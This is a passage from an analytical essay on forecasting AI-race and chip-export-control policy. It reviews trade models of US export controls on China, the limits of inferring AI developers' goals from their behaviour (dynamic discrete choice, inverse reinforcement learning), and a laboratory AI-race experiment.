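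- **Demand in the importing country.** They start with each country's exports to each destination in 1975, and assume that these grew as fast as the destination's imports from everyone else. If Brazil's computer imports from other countries tripled, the instrument assumes that Japan's computer exports to Brazil tripled too.
- **Better aircraft.** Progress in aviation cut transport costs most between countries that are much closer by air than by sea, and for goods that are valuable for their weight.

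The two instruments give similar estimates, 0.31 and 0.33 with one statistical method and 0.51 and 0.49 with another. Ma and colleagues use 0.307 for their main forecasts.

The agreement between the two instruments is reassuring, but both could bias the estimated effect of trade on learning upward. Aircraft carry engineers and salespeople as well as goods, and people spread ideas. Firms in a destination whose imports are booming may also have become more interested in foreign technology. In either case, the estimate would include learning that would have happened without trade.

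The estimate of ν is also an average over ordinary trade in all kinds of goods. When Ma and colleagues estimate ν separately for each sector, the figure for knowledge from computing and electronics is only 0.20. The formula also implies that if trade with a country stops completely, so does all learning from it. But Chinese engineers who could no longer buy American chips would still read papers, take chips apart and hire people. They would have more reason to do so than before, so ν is probably not policy-invariant.

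### The forecast for export controls

Ma and colleagues begin with the world economy of 2015 to 2019 and add a 30% tax on American exports to China in six sectors with military uses: chemicals, rubber and plastics, computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, and transport equipment other than motor vehicles. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. They repeat the exercise with a 100% tax, and with parts of the model switched off:

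| Version of the model | China, 30% tax | US, 30% tax | China, 100% tax | US, 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.39% | −0.06% | −0.82% | −0.05% |
| Amount of research fixed | −0.42% | −0.04% | −0.83% | −0.06% |
| Technology fixed | −0.03% | −0.01% | −0.04% | −0.03% |

If technology is held fixed, China's loss shrinks by more than 90%, so the forecast depends heavily on ν. The higher tax doubles China's loss but barely changes the American loss, which Ma and colleagues call an economic rationale for tightening the controls.

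The paper emphasises that the controls stimulate research in most of the targeted Chinese sectors, but computers and electronics, the sector that contains chips, is an exception. At a 30% tax, Chinese research in this sector falls by 1.2% and American research by 1.1%. Chinese technology in the sector falls by 2.2%, or by 1.5% when the model uses the sector's own ν. A Chinese campaign for self-sufficiency could change this, but the model doesn't include one, because its Chinese firms pursue profits and its Chinese government takes no action.

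Three other features limit how well the forecast applies to AI. It compares two long-run growth paths, so it does not show when the losses occur, although a government in a race to AGI would care mainly about the next few years. The sector is broad enough to include cameras and phones. The forecast also models a tax, which, unlike a ban, raises revenue.

To validate the model, Ma and colleagues feed in the fall in trade barriers between 1996 and 2007. The model predicts that Chinese sectors with more import competition had slower growth in research but faster growth in technology. Earlier studies of Chinese firms found the same pattern, and the model reproduces it only when it includes both links. This is some evidence that both links exist, but it tests the direction of the effects and not their size. It also covers a period when China was opening its markets by choice, and a country under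 an embargo may behave differently. In a June 2026 revision, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) report that they have also validated the model in the context of the American export controls. They still find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

### Two American goals, two opposite policies

The analysis so far took American policy as given. Ma and colleagues also ask which taxes and subsidies on trade with China would be best for the United States if China did not retaliate. The answer depends on the United States' goals.

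| | Goal: higher US income | Goal: higher US income and lower Chinese income |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics exports to China | 65% subsidy | 500% tax, the highest the model allows |
| Electrical equipment exports | 27% subsidy | 500% tax |
| Pharmaceutical exports | 30% subsidy | 39% subsidy |
| Machinery exports | 14% subsidy | 20% subsidy |
| US research on computers and electronics | +375% | +7% |
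| Chinese technology in computers and electronics | +49% | −7.5% |
| US real income | +3.95% | +1.43% |
| Chinese real income | +6.49% | −1.05% |

Both policies also include tariffs on imports from China, which contribute to the changes in income.

If the United States cares only about its own income, it subsidizes electronics exports to China, because the larger market finances more American research, and the results spread to other American industries. China learns from the imported goods and gains even more than the United States does. If the United States also wants China to be poorer, it sets an export tax so high that it amounts to a ban.

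The subsidies are mainly meant to pay for research. If the amount of research is fixed, the best subsidy for computers and electronics drops from 65% to 10%, American income rises by only 0.35% and Chinese income falls by 0.12%. The model in *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, by Bai, Jin and Lu, gives a similar result. When technology does not respond to policy, the best policy is the same tariff for every sector and no support for innovation.

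If the United States can subsidise domestic production directly, it no longer needs to do so through exports. The export subsidy for computers and electronics shrinks to 0.1%, and American income rises by 11.58%. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, similarly propose combining strict export controls with tax credits that replace the research money affected companies would have received from Chinese customers. The model supports the idea that direct subsidies can replace export subsidies. But Ma and colleagues do not model production subsidies for a United States that also wants to weaken China, so they do not test the full proposal.

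The 375% increase in research is hard to believe, because it would require nearly five times as many researchers. In the model any worker can become a researcher, but real chip designers take years to train. The restrictive policy is also not one that an official trying to hold China back would choose, since it taxes exports of food and textiles at 500% while subsidising chemicals and machinery, two of the sectors with military uses.

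### How much must the United States want China to be poorer?

In the second column, the United States maximises

(change in US income) − w × (change in Chinese income)

Ma and colleagues set w at 0.1, based on work by the economist Mathias Thoenig in which a country is willing to give up 8 to 10% of its income to engage in a conflict. That figure is for a whole conflict, and it is not obvious how to convert it into the amount a country would give up for each percent of a rival's income.

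There is a more serious problem, which is that their results do not fit this weight. The two policies can be scored with the formula:

| Weight w | Score of the subsidies | Score of the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

At a weight w of 0.1, the subsidies score more than twice as high as the restrictions, so the restrictions cannot be the best policy. They beat the subsidies only if w is above about 0.33, meaning the United States would give up a third of a percent of its own income to lower China's by one percent. Either the computer's search stopped before finding the best policy, or the calculation used a larger weight than the text gives. The reversal still occurs, but only if the United States puts much more weight on lowering China's income than Ma and colleagues state. Their 2026 revision considers geopolitical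 concerns of varying strength.

Income may also be the wrong target. Ma and colleagues note that the official aim of the US controls is to slow Chinese progress in fields like semiconductors and AI. Compared with the other policy, the restrictions lower Chinese technology in computers and electronics by 56 percentage points and American income by 2.5. A government willing to give up 0.05% of its income for each one percent reduction in that technology would therefore prefer the restrictions. The restrictions were not designed for that goal, so the true point at which a government would switch to them would be somewhat different.

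A forecaster could know exactly how firms respond to trade policy and still not know whether the United States would subsidise chip exports or ban them, because that choice also depends on the government's goals. Its beliefs can matter as much as its goals. The International Center for Law and Economics argues that the right export controls depend on forecasts of AI progress and of China's technological path.

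### Which responses other models include

Funke and Wende's 2022 model represents a ban more directly, by removing a share of chip varieties from the Chinese market. It treats cutting-edge chips, but not lower-grade ones, as hard to replace. If the United States alone bans 80% of its varieties, Chinese GDP falls by just over 0.6%. If its allies join in for cutting-edge chips, GDP falls by almost 1.1% in the following year. American chipmakers lose revenue, Chinese makers of lower-grade chips gain some, and chipmakers elsewhere gain if the United States acts alone.

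Funke and Wende also compare a ban with a tax. A 400% export tax makes chips five times as expensive, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets 80% fewer, the same reduction as under the ban. The ban removes some chips altogether, while the tax sends Chinese money abroad, but in their simulations Chinese GDP falls by about the same amount under both. If that also holds in Ma and colleagues' model, their use of a tax biases the American result upward more than it distorts the Chinese one. Firms in Funke and Wende's model can enter or leave the market and change what they sell, but they do not do research to catch up, and governments do not react.

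Research is central to *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024), which models foundries, the companies that make chips for firms that only design them. Each foundry chooses how much to spend on research, where to build plants and how much capacity to install, knowing that trade might break down. Miao estimated research costs from the foundries' record of upgrades. Followers pay only 22% as much as the leader for each unit of research, because they can learn from the leader.

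Miao studies the rule in the American CHIPS Act that companies taking its subsidies may not expand in countries such as China, which is a condition on subsidies rather than an export control. Miao finds that the rule could help Chinese foundries catch up, since they would have their home market to themselves if trade broke down. The effect depends on how well the rule keeps knowledge from spreading, how large the Chinese market is and how likely a breakdown is. Foundries also complicate Ma and colleagues' forecast, because trade statistics usually count a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for an American designer as a Taiwanese export. A tax on American exports therefore misses many of the chips that the real controls cover.

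Miao also calculates that the Act's 25% subsidy is optimal for the United States if the risk of a breakdown in trade is 35%. We can infer that Congress believed the risk was about that high only if its goal was the welfare of American consumers, as Miao's model assumes. Members who cared about jobs or military supply could have chosen the same subsidy even if they thought the risk was much lower.

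Only *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* models Chinese policy as a response to US controls. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other reacts, as the government and the firms do in Brander and Spencer's theory. The United States chooses how strict to make its controls, on a continuous scale, and China then chooses its reply. The article concludes that the United States can use its current lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. Since each country is a single player, the game cannot represent a chipmaker lobbying against its own government's controls.

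The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes a much simpler approach. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they could no longer sell to China at all, which goes far beyond the actual controls. The calculation has four steps:

1. China bought chips worth 151 billion dollars in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, or 77 billion.
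2. Full decoupling removes all of these sales.
3. American chipmakers spend 17.7% of revenue on research, so research falls by about 14 billion dollars a year, or 24%.
4. Firms from other countries take over the lost sales in proportion to their existing market shares. South Korean firms gain 21 billion and Chinese firms 9 billion.

This calculation extrapolates from fixed ratios and does not model anyone's goals or choices, so it is not a structural model. It shows Chinese firms gaining little because their market share is small today, even though losing every American supplier would give China a strong reason to expand those firms.

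Estimates of how much export controls reduce research also depend on how they treat lost sales. In ITIF's mildest scenario, American firms lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and cut their research by 2.4%. In Ma and colleagues' model, even a 100% export tax cuts American research on computers and electronics by only 1%. The sectors differ, but both calculations tie research to sales at similar rates, 17.7% and about 16%. The main difference is that Ma and colleagues let prices and wages adjust and firms sell more elsewhere, while ITIF assumes the lost sales are not replaced.

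The assumption that firms can sell elsewhere may be closer to the truth for AI chips, because they have been scarce. Bloomfield and Gordon discuss the objection that if factories are already at full capacity, losing Chinese buyers lowers the price of chips but not the number sold. They reply that companies plan research over many years and will still plan less of it for a smaller market.

ITIF concludes that policymakers should keep semiconductor export controls to a minimum. Its supporters include corporations, according to a note on Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an article by ITIF's president. This support is a reason to check which assumptions make the losses large, but not to reject the arithmetic.

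| Model | Responses in the model | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Sales, wages, research and learning through trade | Chinese policy and the elasticity of diffusion |
| Funke and Wende | Firms' entry, exit and sales | Both governments' policies, firms' technology |
| Miao | Foundries' research, plant locations and capacity | Both governments' policies, the risk of a breakdown in trade |
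| *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* | China's reply to American controls | Each country's unity as a single player |
| ITIF | None | Research as a share of revenue, rivals' relative market shares |

*Ball game's over* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have since kept domestic AI companies from buying advanced chips that Washington had approved for sale. No model in the table that treats Chinese policy as fixed could have predicted this.

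Work on AI chips tends to take export controls as given. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when a developer should publish its AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, and treats national chip policy as an outside input. It notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) uses hardware trends to calculate how large a performance gap the export rules could create. Neither paper derives the controls from a government's goals.

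### Selling chips in order to be able to stop

A government may also want leverage, the ability to demand something in return for continued sales. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) treat economic threats as a form of coercion and show how to model them with simple tools. The strongest threats concern choke points, which they define as cases where the threatening country has a dominant share of the target's market for an input and the target has difficulty finding alternatives (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade*, 2026).

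Suppose losing American chips would cost China 30 billion dollars a year, even after it switched to the next best chips. China would then make concessions worth at most 30 billion a year to keep its access. If cheap American chips discourage Chinese firms from developing their own, the cost of losing access might rise to 50 billion, which would increase American leverage. A long ban has the opposite effect, because it gives China time and reason to develop alternatives. If the United States wanted leverage, it would therefore keep selling chips, perhaps even at a loss. Ma and colleagues derive the same policy from a quite different goal.

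The threat must also be believable. In *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, Frieden (2026) objects that much of this literature looks only at the benefits of economic pressure. Stopping exports means giving up a profitable market, and domestic politics may determine whether a government can do that. If the United States would lose more by carrying out the threat than it would gain from the concession, China can ignore the threat.

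*Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes American controls that are also meant to raise revenue, support domestic industry and provide leverage in trade talks. One is a tariff on exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. A government could have chosen this tariff to raise money, to gain leverage or to handicap China only modestly.

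## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour

Two AI developers, A and B, have raced in every year on record, and so have their rivals. Each developer's payoff depends on what its rival does:

| | A races | A slows | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival races | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rival slows | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose developer A is in a prisoner's dilemma and developer B is in a stag hunt, and each faces a rival that always races. Both developers race and both get a payoff of 5, so nobody could tell from the record which game either is in. A longer record would contain the same choices, and exact payoff figures would not help because the payoffs are equal.

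Then a new rule makes the rivals slow. A keeps racing, which gives it 8 instead of 6. B slows for the same reason.

This can happen even if the rivals don't always race. If they slow unpredictably in one year out of three, B still expects 5.3 from racing and only 4 from slowing, so its choices match A's. B would slow only if it thought its rival was at least 60% likely to slow.

### How much the choices leave open

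Economists study this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which someone repeatedly picks from a few options and each choice affects the next situation. The researcher sees how often people choose each option in each situation and tries to infer the payoffs behind the choices. John Rust showed in 1994 that this is generally impossible without further assumptions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined exactly how much must be assumed to infer the payoffs.

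Part of the result follows from counting. If a developer can race or slow in each of ten situations, it has 20 payoffs. But the record contains only ten independent numbers, the frequency of racing in each situation, because the frequency of slowing is whatever remains. Ten of the payoffs can therefore take any value, provided the other ten are chosen to match the record.

Magnac and Thesmar prove that if a researcher assumes how much a decision-maker discounts the future, how random influences on its choices are distributed, and what one of its options is worth, then exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. Different assumptions give a different set that fits equally well.

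Even foresight is hard to detect from behaviour. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by the economist Charles Manski that for any model of this kind in which people look ahead, there is another that fits the same choices but in which they ignore the future. The two models could predict different responses to a cap on AI research announced a year in advance, because a developer that looks ahead might stockpile chips before the cap begins, while one that ignores the future would not.

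An invented example shows how different goals can produce the same behaviour over time. Two developers are deciding when to start and stop a frontier AI programme, and both value next year's money at 90% of this year's. One rents some of its chips and the other owns them. We assume chips keep their value.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Renter | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the programme | 1,000 | 2,000 |
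| Running it for a year | 300 | 200 |
| Money back on stopping | 0 | 1,000 |

If the renter runs the programme for two years, it pays 1,000 + 300 + 270, or 1,570 million in today's money. The owner pays 2,000 + 200 + 180 and then sells its chips for 1,000, which is worth 810 today, so its total is also 1,570. The totals also match for any other number of years. If the two developers expect the same revenue, they start and stop in the same circumstances, so a researcher who sees only the starts and stops cannot tell the renter from the owner.

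### Rules that can be forecast anyway

Suppose the government pays any developer a flat 200 million dollars for starting a programme. The total falls to 1,370 million for both the renter and the owner, so they respond the same way and the researcher does not need to know who owns the chips. If the government instead pays 20% of start-up costs, the renter receives 200 million and the owner 400 million, so the owner has more reason to start. The forecast then depends on who owns the chips, which the record does not show.

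*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) turns this into a general test. A forecast of behaviour under a new rule is identified if every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to the same forecast. The paper proves that the forecast is identified when the rule adds amounts the researcher can specify in advance. It is also identified when the rule removes an option, because renter and owner have equal costs on every path that remains open. It is generally not identified when the rule changes payoffs by a percentage, changes how one situation leads to the next, or gives one group the payoffs of another.

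A study of American farmland by Kalouptsidi and colleagues shows how badly a forecast can fail. An earlier model of farmers' planting decisions had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, for lack of better information. The researchers used land prices to estimate these costs and rejected the assumption that they were zero. The two versions of the model gave the same forecast for a lasting change in crop returns, but different forecasts for a tax that made replanting more expensive, some of them in opposite directions.

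Applied to a single AI developer, the test sorts policies like this:

| Policy | Effect on the developer's payoffs | Do past choices settle the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee for each large training run | Adds a known amount | Yes |
| A ban on training runs above a certain size | Removes an option | Usually |
| A subsidy for a percentage of safety costs | Scales an unknown amount | Generally not |
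| A fine for each serious incident | Adds the fine times an unknown chance of an incident | Not unless the chance is known |
| Power for the government to close a developer and seize its chips | Changes what may happen next, and worries the owner more than the renter | Not without further assumptions |

The favourable cases need two qualifications. To predict the response to the fee, the forecaster must know how much a dollar matters to the developer compared with its other motives, and may not be able to learn this from records of a time without fees. A restriction can also give developers a reason to do something new, such as misreporting their research under Larsen and Dean's cap. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that a forecast with an added option is identified if the option's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of existing options. The payoff from misreporting is unlikely to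 meet this condition because it depends on the chance of getting caught.

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that many policy questions require only some combination of a model's parameters, which is often much easier to learn than each parameter separately. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's Maxim.

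The two developers with identical budgets from the example of the fine illustrate this. Their budget records determine only the product of two parameters, how dangerous their systems are and how much an incident would cost them, and that product is 0.01 for both. If the government taxes spending on speed at 36 cents per dollar, the best safety share becomes the square root of 0.01/0.64, or 12.5%, and each developer spends $50 million of its $400 million on safety. This forecast requires only the product, whereas the forecast for the fine required the two parameters separately. Gan's contest parameter, which the fit ties to the prize share, has the same limitation.

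The combination must still be policy-invariant, just as the separate parameters would have to be.

These results are much weaker when developers respond to each other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that in games even adding a known amount to payoffs can have an effect that nobody can identify. For example, under a levy of 1 on racing, A and B each get 4 from racing and 2 from slowing when the rival races, so both keep racing. But the rival pays the levy too. If that makes the rival slow, A still races, because it gets 7 from racing and 6 from slowing, while B slows, because it gets 5 from racing and 8 from slowing. A fixed fee on training runs is therefore on the favourable side of the table only for a developer whose rivals will not change course.

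### Developers who may not be rational

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to get machines to learn a task by watching an expert. The machine has to infer the reward function, which is the score that the expert is trying to maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the behaviour equally well. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then as good as any other. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This lets a machine choose one reward function, but it is no reason to think that a developer has that goal.

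Such methods also assume that the expert is good at pursuing its goal. Most assume one of three links between goals and behaviour, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). The simplest is that the expert always chooses the best option. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the expert chooses better options more often.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without any such assumption. (Stuart Armstrong is also one of the three who wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.) They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, they prove, some planner connects the two. A developer that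 always races could be any of the following:

- a competent developer that wants to race
- a developer that races out of habit, whatever it wants
- a developer that wants to slow down and gets every decision exactly wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the possibility that an agent has the opposite of its apparent goal and consistently acts against it, although most people would dismiss this as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent's goal and its planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. Reversing both adds only a few symbols. Explanations such as pure habit are even shorter than the one most people would find reasonable, because they need only a description of the behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments does not help either. Armstrong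 and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they err, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

Their result matters less for forecasting than for the problem they had in mind, which was building a machine to serve a person's goals. Such a machine can fail even if it predicts the person perfectly, because accurate predictions do not identify the person's goals. A forecaster needs only the predictions. But the record contains no behaviour under a rule that does not exist yet, and the explanations predict different responses to such a rule. In the example of the fine, the developer that maximised profit doubled its safety spending, while the one that followed a custom did nothing.

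For a company, the missing assumption might be that it wants to survive and make money and is reasonably good at both. That is far more plausible than assuming that the company consistently acts against its own goals. Its advantage over assuming that the company acts out of habit is less clear, and the forecast could double depending on which of these two we choose.

### Unworried or indifferent

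A competent developer may also race because it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or because it cares little about one. Suppose two developers would each gain $10 billion by racing. The unworried developer believes racing raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and would count a catastrophe as a $500 billion loss. The indifferent developer believes racing raises the chance by 50 points, but counts only the $10 billion of its own money that it would lose. Each has an expected loss of $5 billion, which is less than the gain, so both race.

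Making racing less profitable would not distinguish them, because both would stop once the gain fell below 5 billion. Other policies would:

| Change | Unworried developer | Indifferent developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Expected loss 5 billion, races | Expected loss 5 billion, races |
| A tax of 6 billion on the gain from racing | Gain 4 billion, slows | Gain 4 billion, slows |
| Research convinces both that racing adds 10 points | Expected loss 50 billion, slows | Expected loss 1 billion, races |
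| An extra liability of 20 billion after a catastrophe | Expected loss 5.2 billion, races | Expected loss 15 billion, slows |

A government that wrongly took the developer to be indifferent would impose the liability and see no effect. One that wrongly took it to be unworried would publish the research, and make it keener to race than before. (The table also assumes that after a catastrophe somebody is left to collect the 20 billion.)

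Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players often offer half, which many economists took as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers six types of player, who combine two goals with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With 100 dollars to divide, they offer:

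| Goal | Optimistic belief | Middle belief | Pessimistic belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible for oneself | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| A fair outcome | 50 | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer half, including two who care only about their own money.

Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their goals to infer. Manski considers the assumption often "implausible in the extreme", because people have the same trouble learning from limited data as the economists who study them. He showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college would earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings. Likewise, a researcher who thought the risk from AI was high, and assumed that developers knew the true risk, might wrongly conclude that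 developers did not care about it. The assumption is especially weak here, since developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities and to combine the answers with data on their choices. Economists have done this in surveys since the early 1990s for events such as losing a job or being the victim of a crime. A survey of AI executives could do the same, but it would have to ask for both the chance of a catastrophe if the company races and the chance if it slows. The single figures executives give in interviews are of little use here. An executive who puts the risk at 25% either way has no selfish reason to slow down, while one who puts it at 5% if the company races and 1% if it slows may have a strong one.

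Honesty is a greater problem here than in Manski's surveys, where a worker who reports a 20% chance of losing a job has nothing to gain by exaggerating. An executive's answer could affect regulation, lawsuits and the share price. A confidential survey would help somewhat. Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range of probabilities if they are unsure, which would suit this kind of question. Forecasters also need to know what people will believe under the new rule, which may differ from what they believe now. For example, a strict law might convince some developers that the danger is real.

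### Known goals and more than one outcome

Even complete knowledge of goals may not be enough to predict which outcome will occur, as the stag hunt and Polborn's model showed. Two developers with B's payoffs could both race or both slow down, and neither would gain by changing course alone in either case.

A forecaster can reasonably assume that developers will stay in their current equilibrium after a minor policy change. But a major new rule could change what developers expect of each other, and they might then move from racing to slowing even if the rule barely changed their payoffs.

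The forecaster can instead forecast a range. Suppose that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 20% if both developers race, 12% if one does, and 5% if neither does. A forecaster who has only seen everyone race has learned only the payoffs against a racing rival, 5 and 2, and doesn't know whether these developers are like A, B or neither.

With a levy of 1 on racing, a developer whose rival races gets 4 from racing and 2 from slowing. Both may therefore keep racing, but both may also slow if they are like B, so the risk is between 5% and 20%. With a levy of 4, a developer whose rival races gets 1 from racing and 2 from slowing. Both racing is no longer an equilibrium, whatever their payoffs are against a rival that slows. If neither developer chooses at random, at least one slows and the risk is at most 12%. The forecaster still cannot predict the exact outcome, but can then rule out both developers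 racing under the higher levy.

Economists call this partial identification. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, calculates the narrowest range of forecasts that the data and the assumptions allow. If the forecast is a single number, such as the average gain from a policy, the possible values form an interval. In the case of the subsidy for start-up costs, if the forecaster knows only that starting a programme costs between 1 and 2 billion dollars, a 20% subsidy is worth between 200 and 400 million. The response then lies between the responses to flat grants of those two amounts. For a single developer, past choices can determine the responses to both grants.

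For games, *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) offers a method that researchers can add to any existing result on identifying a game's parameters, so they need not start again for each new policy. Ranges can be too wide to be useful. A range of 5% to 20% is not much of a forecast, but reporting it is still more honest than reporting only the 20% that comes from picking the racing equilibrium.

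### What would reveal a developer's goals

We can't infer a developer's goals from a record of constant racing, but we may be able to if we observe the same developer in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if choices contain some randomness, observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments or at two different levels of patience can resolve the ambiguity about its rewards.

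*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out how much variation is needed to recover players' payoffs from their behaviour. It distinguishes changes in how today's choices lead to tomorrow's situation from changes in how rivals behave, and shows that no amount of one can replace the other. For example, a fall in the price of chips may reveal a good deal about a developer's costs, but if its rivals keep racing, the price change does not show what the developer would do against a slower rival.

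To identify payoffs that may depend on rivals in any way at all, a researcher needs to observe the developer under at least

(M × B − 1) / (M − 1)

different patterns of rival behaviour, rounded up, where M is the number of situations and B is the number of combinations of actions that rivals can take. A developer with four rivals, each of which can race or slow, faces 16 combinations. With ten situations, it takes 18 different patterns. If the researcher is willing to assume that each additional racing rival changes the payoff by the same amount, 2 replaces 16 in the formula and three patterns are enough. The assumption does most of the work here, and if one rival matters much more than the others, it is false.

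The patterns must also differ by a good margin. Suppose B sometimes chooses the worse option, and races with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) when racing has an average advantage of d. If its rival slows 10% of the time, that advantage is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2, or 2.5, and B races 92.4% of the time. A developer that gains 2.5 from racing no matter what its rival does would race just as often. If the rival starts to slow 50% of the time, B's advantage falls to 0.5 and it races only 62% of the time, while the other developer still races 92.4% of the time. About 14 decisions under each pattern would usually be enough to tell the two developers apart. But if the rival goes from slowing 10% of the time to slowing 11%, B's racing falls only from 92.4% to 92.1%, and the researcher would need about 45,000 decisions under each pattern.

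Liu and Lin prove a general version of this. When rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, estimating an effect that depends on one rival at a time takes about a hundred times as much data, and estimating an effect that depends on two rivals jointly takes about ten thousand times as much.

American Airlines and Southwest illustrate the problem. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, but Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there is little evidence of what American does without it. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest has a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole observed range of behaviour. Narrowing that margin to the width of the range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

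AI developers provide much less than that. If five developers each make four major decisions a year about how fast to go, they will make 80 in four years. Outsiders see few of these decisions directly, and the decisions are not independent, since all five developers follow the same news and use similar chips. Liu and Lin also assume that a player's goals stay the same from one environment to the next. That is a strong assumption for AI companies over four years in which they have grown enormously and changed what they sell.

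Each of the ambiguities described so far would call for a different kind of evidence:

| What is unknown | What would reveal it | Why there is little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer slows when its rivals do | A court order or accident that stops its rivals but does not affect it otherwise | Rivals seldom stop, and an accident would also change beliefs about the danger |
| How much a dollar matters compared with other motives | A fee on large training runs, charged at several rates | A developer usually trains a model once for the whole world, so different rates in different places do not give separate decisions |
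| Whether it is unworried or indifferent | A change in liability, or a confidential survey of beliefs | Liability rules seldom change, and executives have reasons to shade their answers |
| Start-up, running and exit costs | Company accounts and prices of second-hand chips | Companies keep many of these figures secret |

Prices can sometimes replace missing variation in behaviour, as land prices did for the farmers. A developer's market value measures what investors expect its future profits to be worth, so a change in that value after a new rule might be informative. But it would not show how much the developer's leaders care about anything other than profit.

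A government could also create the variation deliberately, for instance by choosing some developers by lot and charging them a fee on training runs a year before the others. If the fee slowed those developers, the others would face slower rivals for a year, and their response would show whether they were more like A or like B. With five developers, though, the government would learn this about only two or three of them, and it would have to explain to the developers it charged first why their competitors were not being charged.

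## Experiments on how players behave in a modelled race

In a laboratory, researchers can create the variation that real AI races lack, and they set the players' payoffs and so know them. A race experiment can therefore test whether players who know what they stand to gain find the best way to pursue it, as most of the models so far assume.

### Two strangers and a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In each round, both players choose at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount, in units worth two pence:

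| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied companies get 50 each. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. The loser faces no setback and keeps its round payoffs.

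If both companies always choose Safe, each expects 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even at the higher risks, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium, because a company can get half a step ahead of a rival that always chooses Safe, and win the whole prize, by making one Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a risk of only 10%.

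At 90% risk, a company can also earn more by losing the race. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a company that starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units. If it matched the rival from the start, it would tie and expect to earn 7. At 60% risk, a tie is worth 27, so matching is better. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that the equilibrium is aggressive at 10% and 60% and cautious at 90%. Players who maximised their earnings should therefore behave very differently at 60% and 90%.

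### The planned tests

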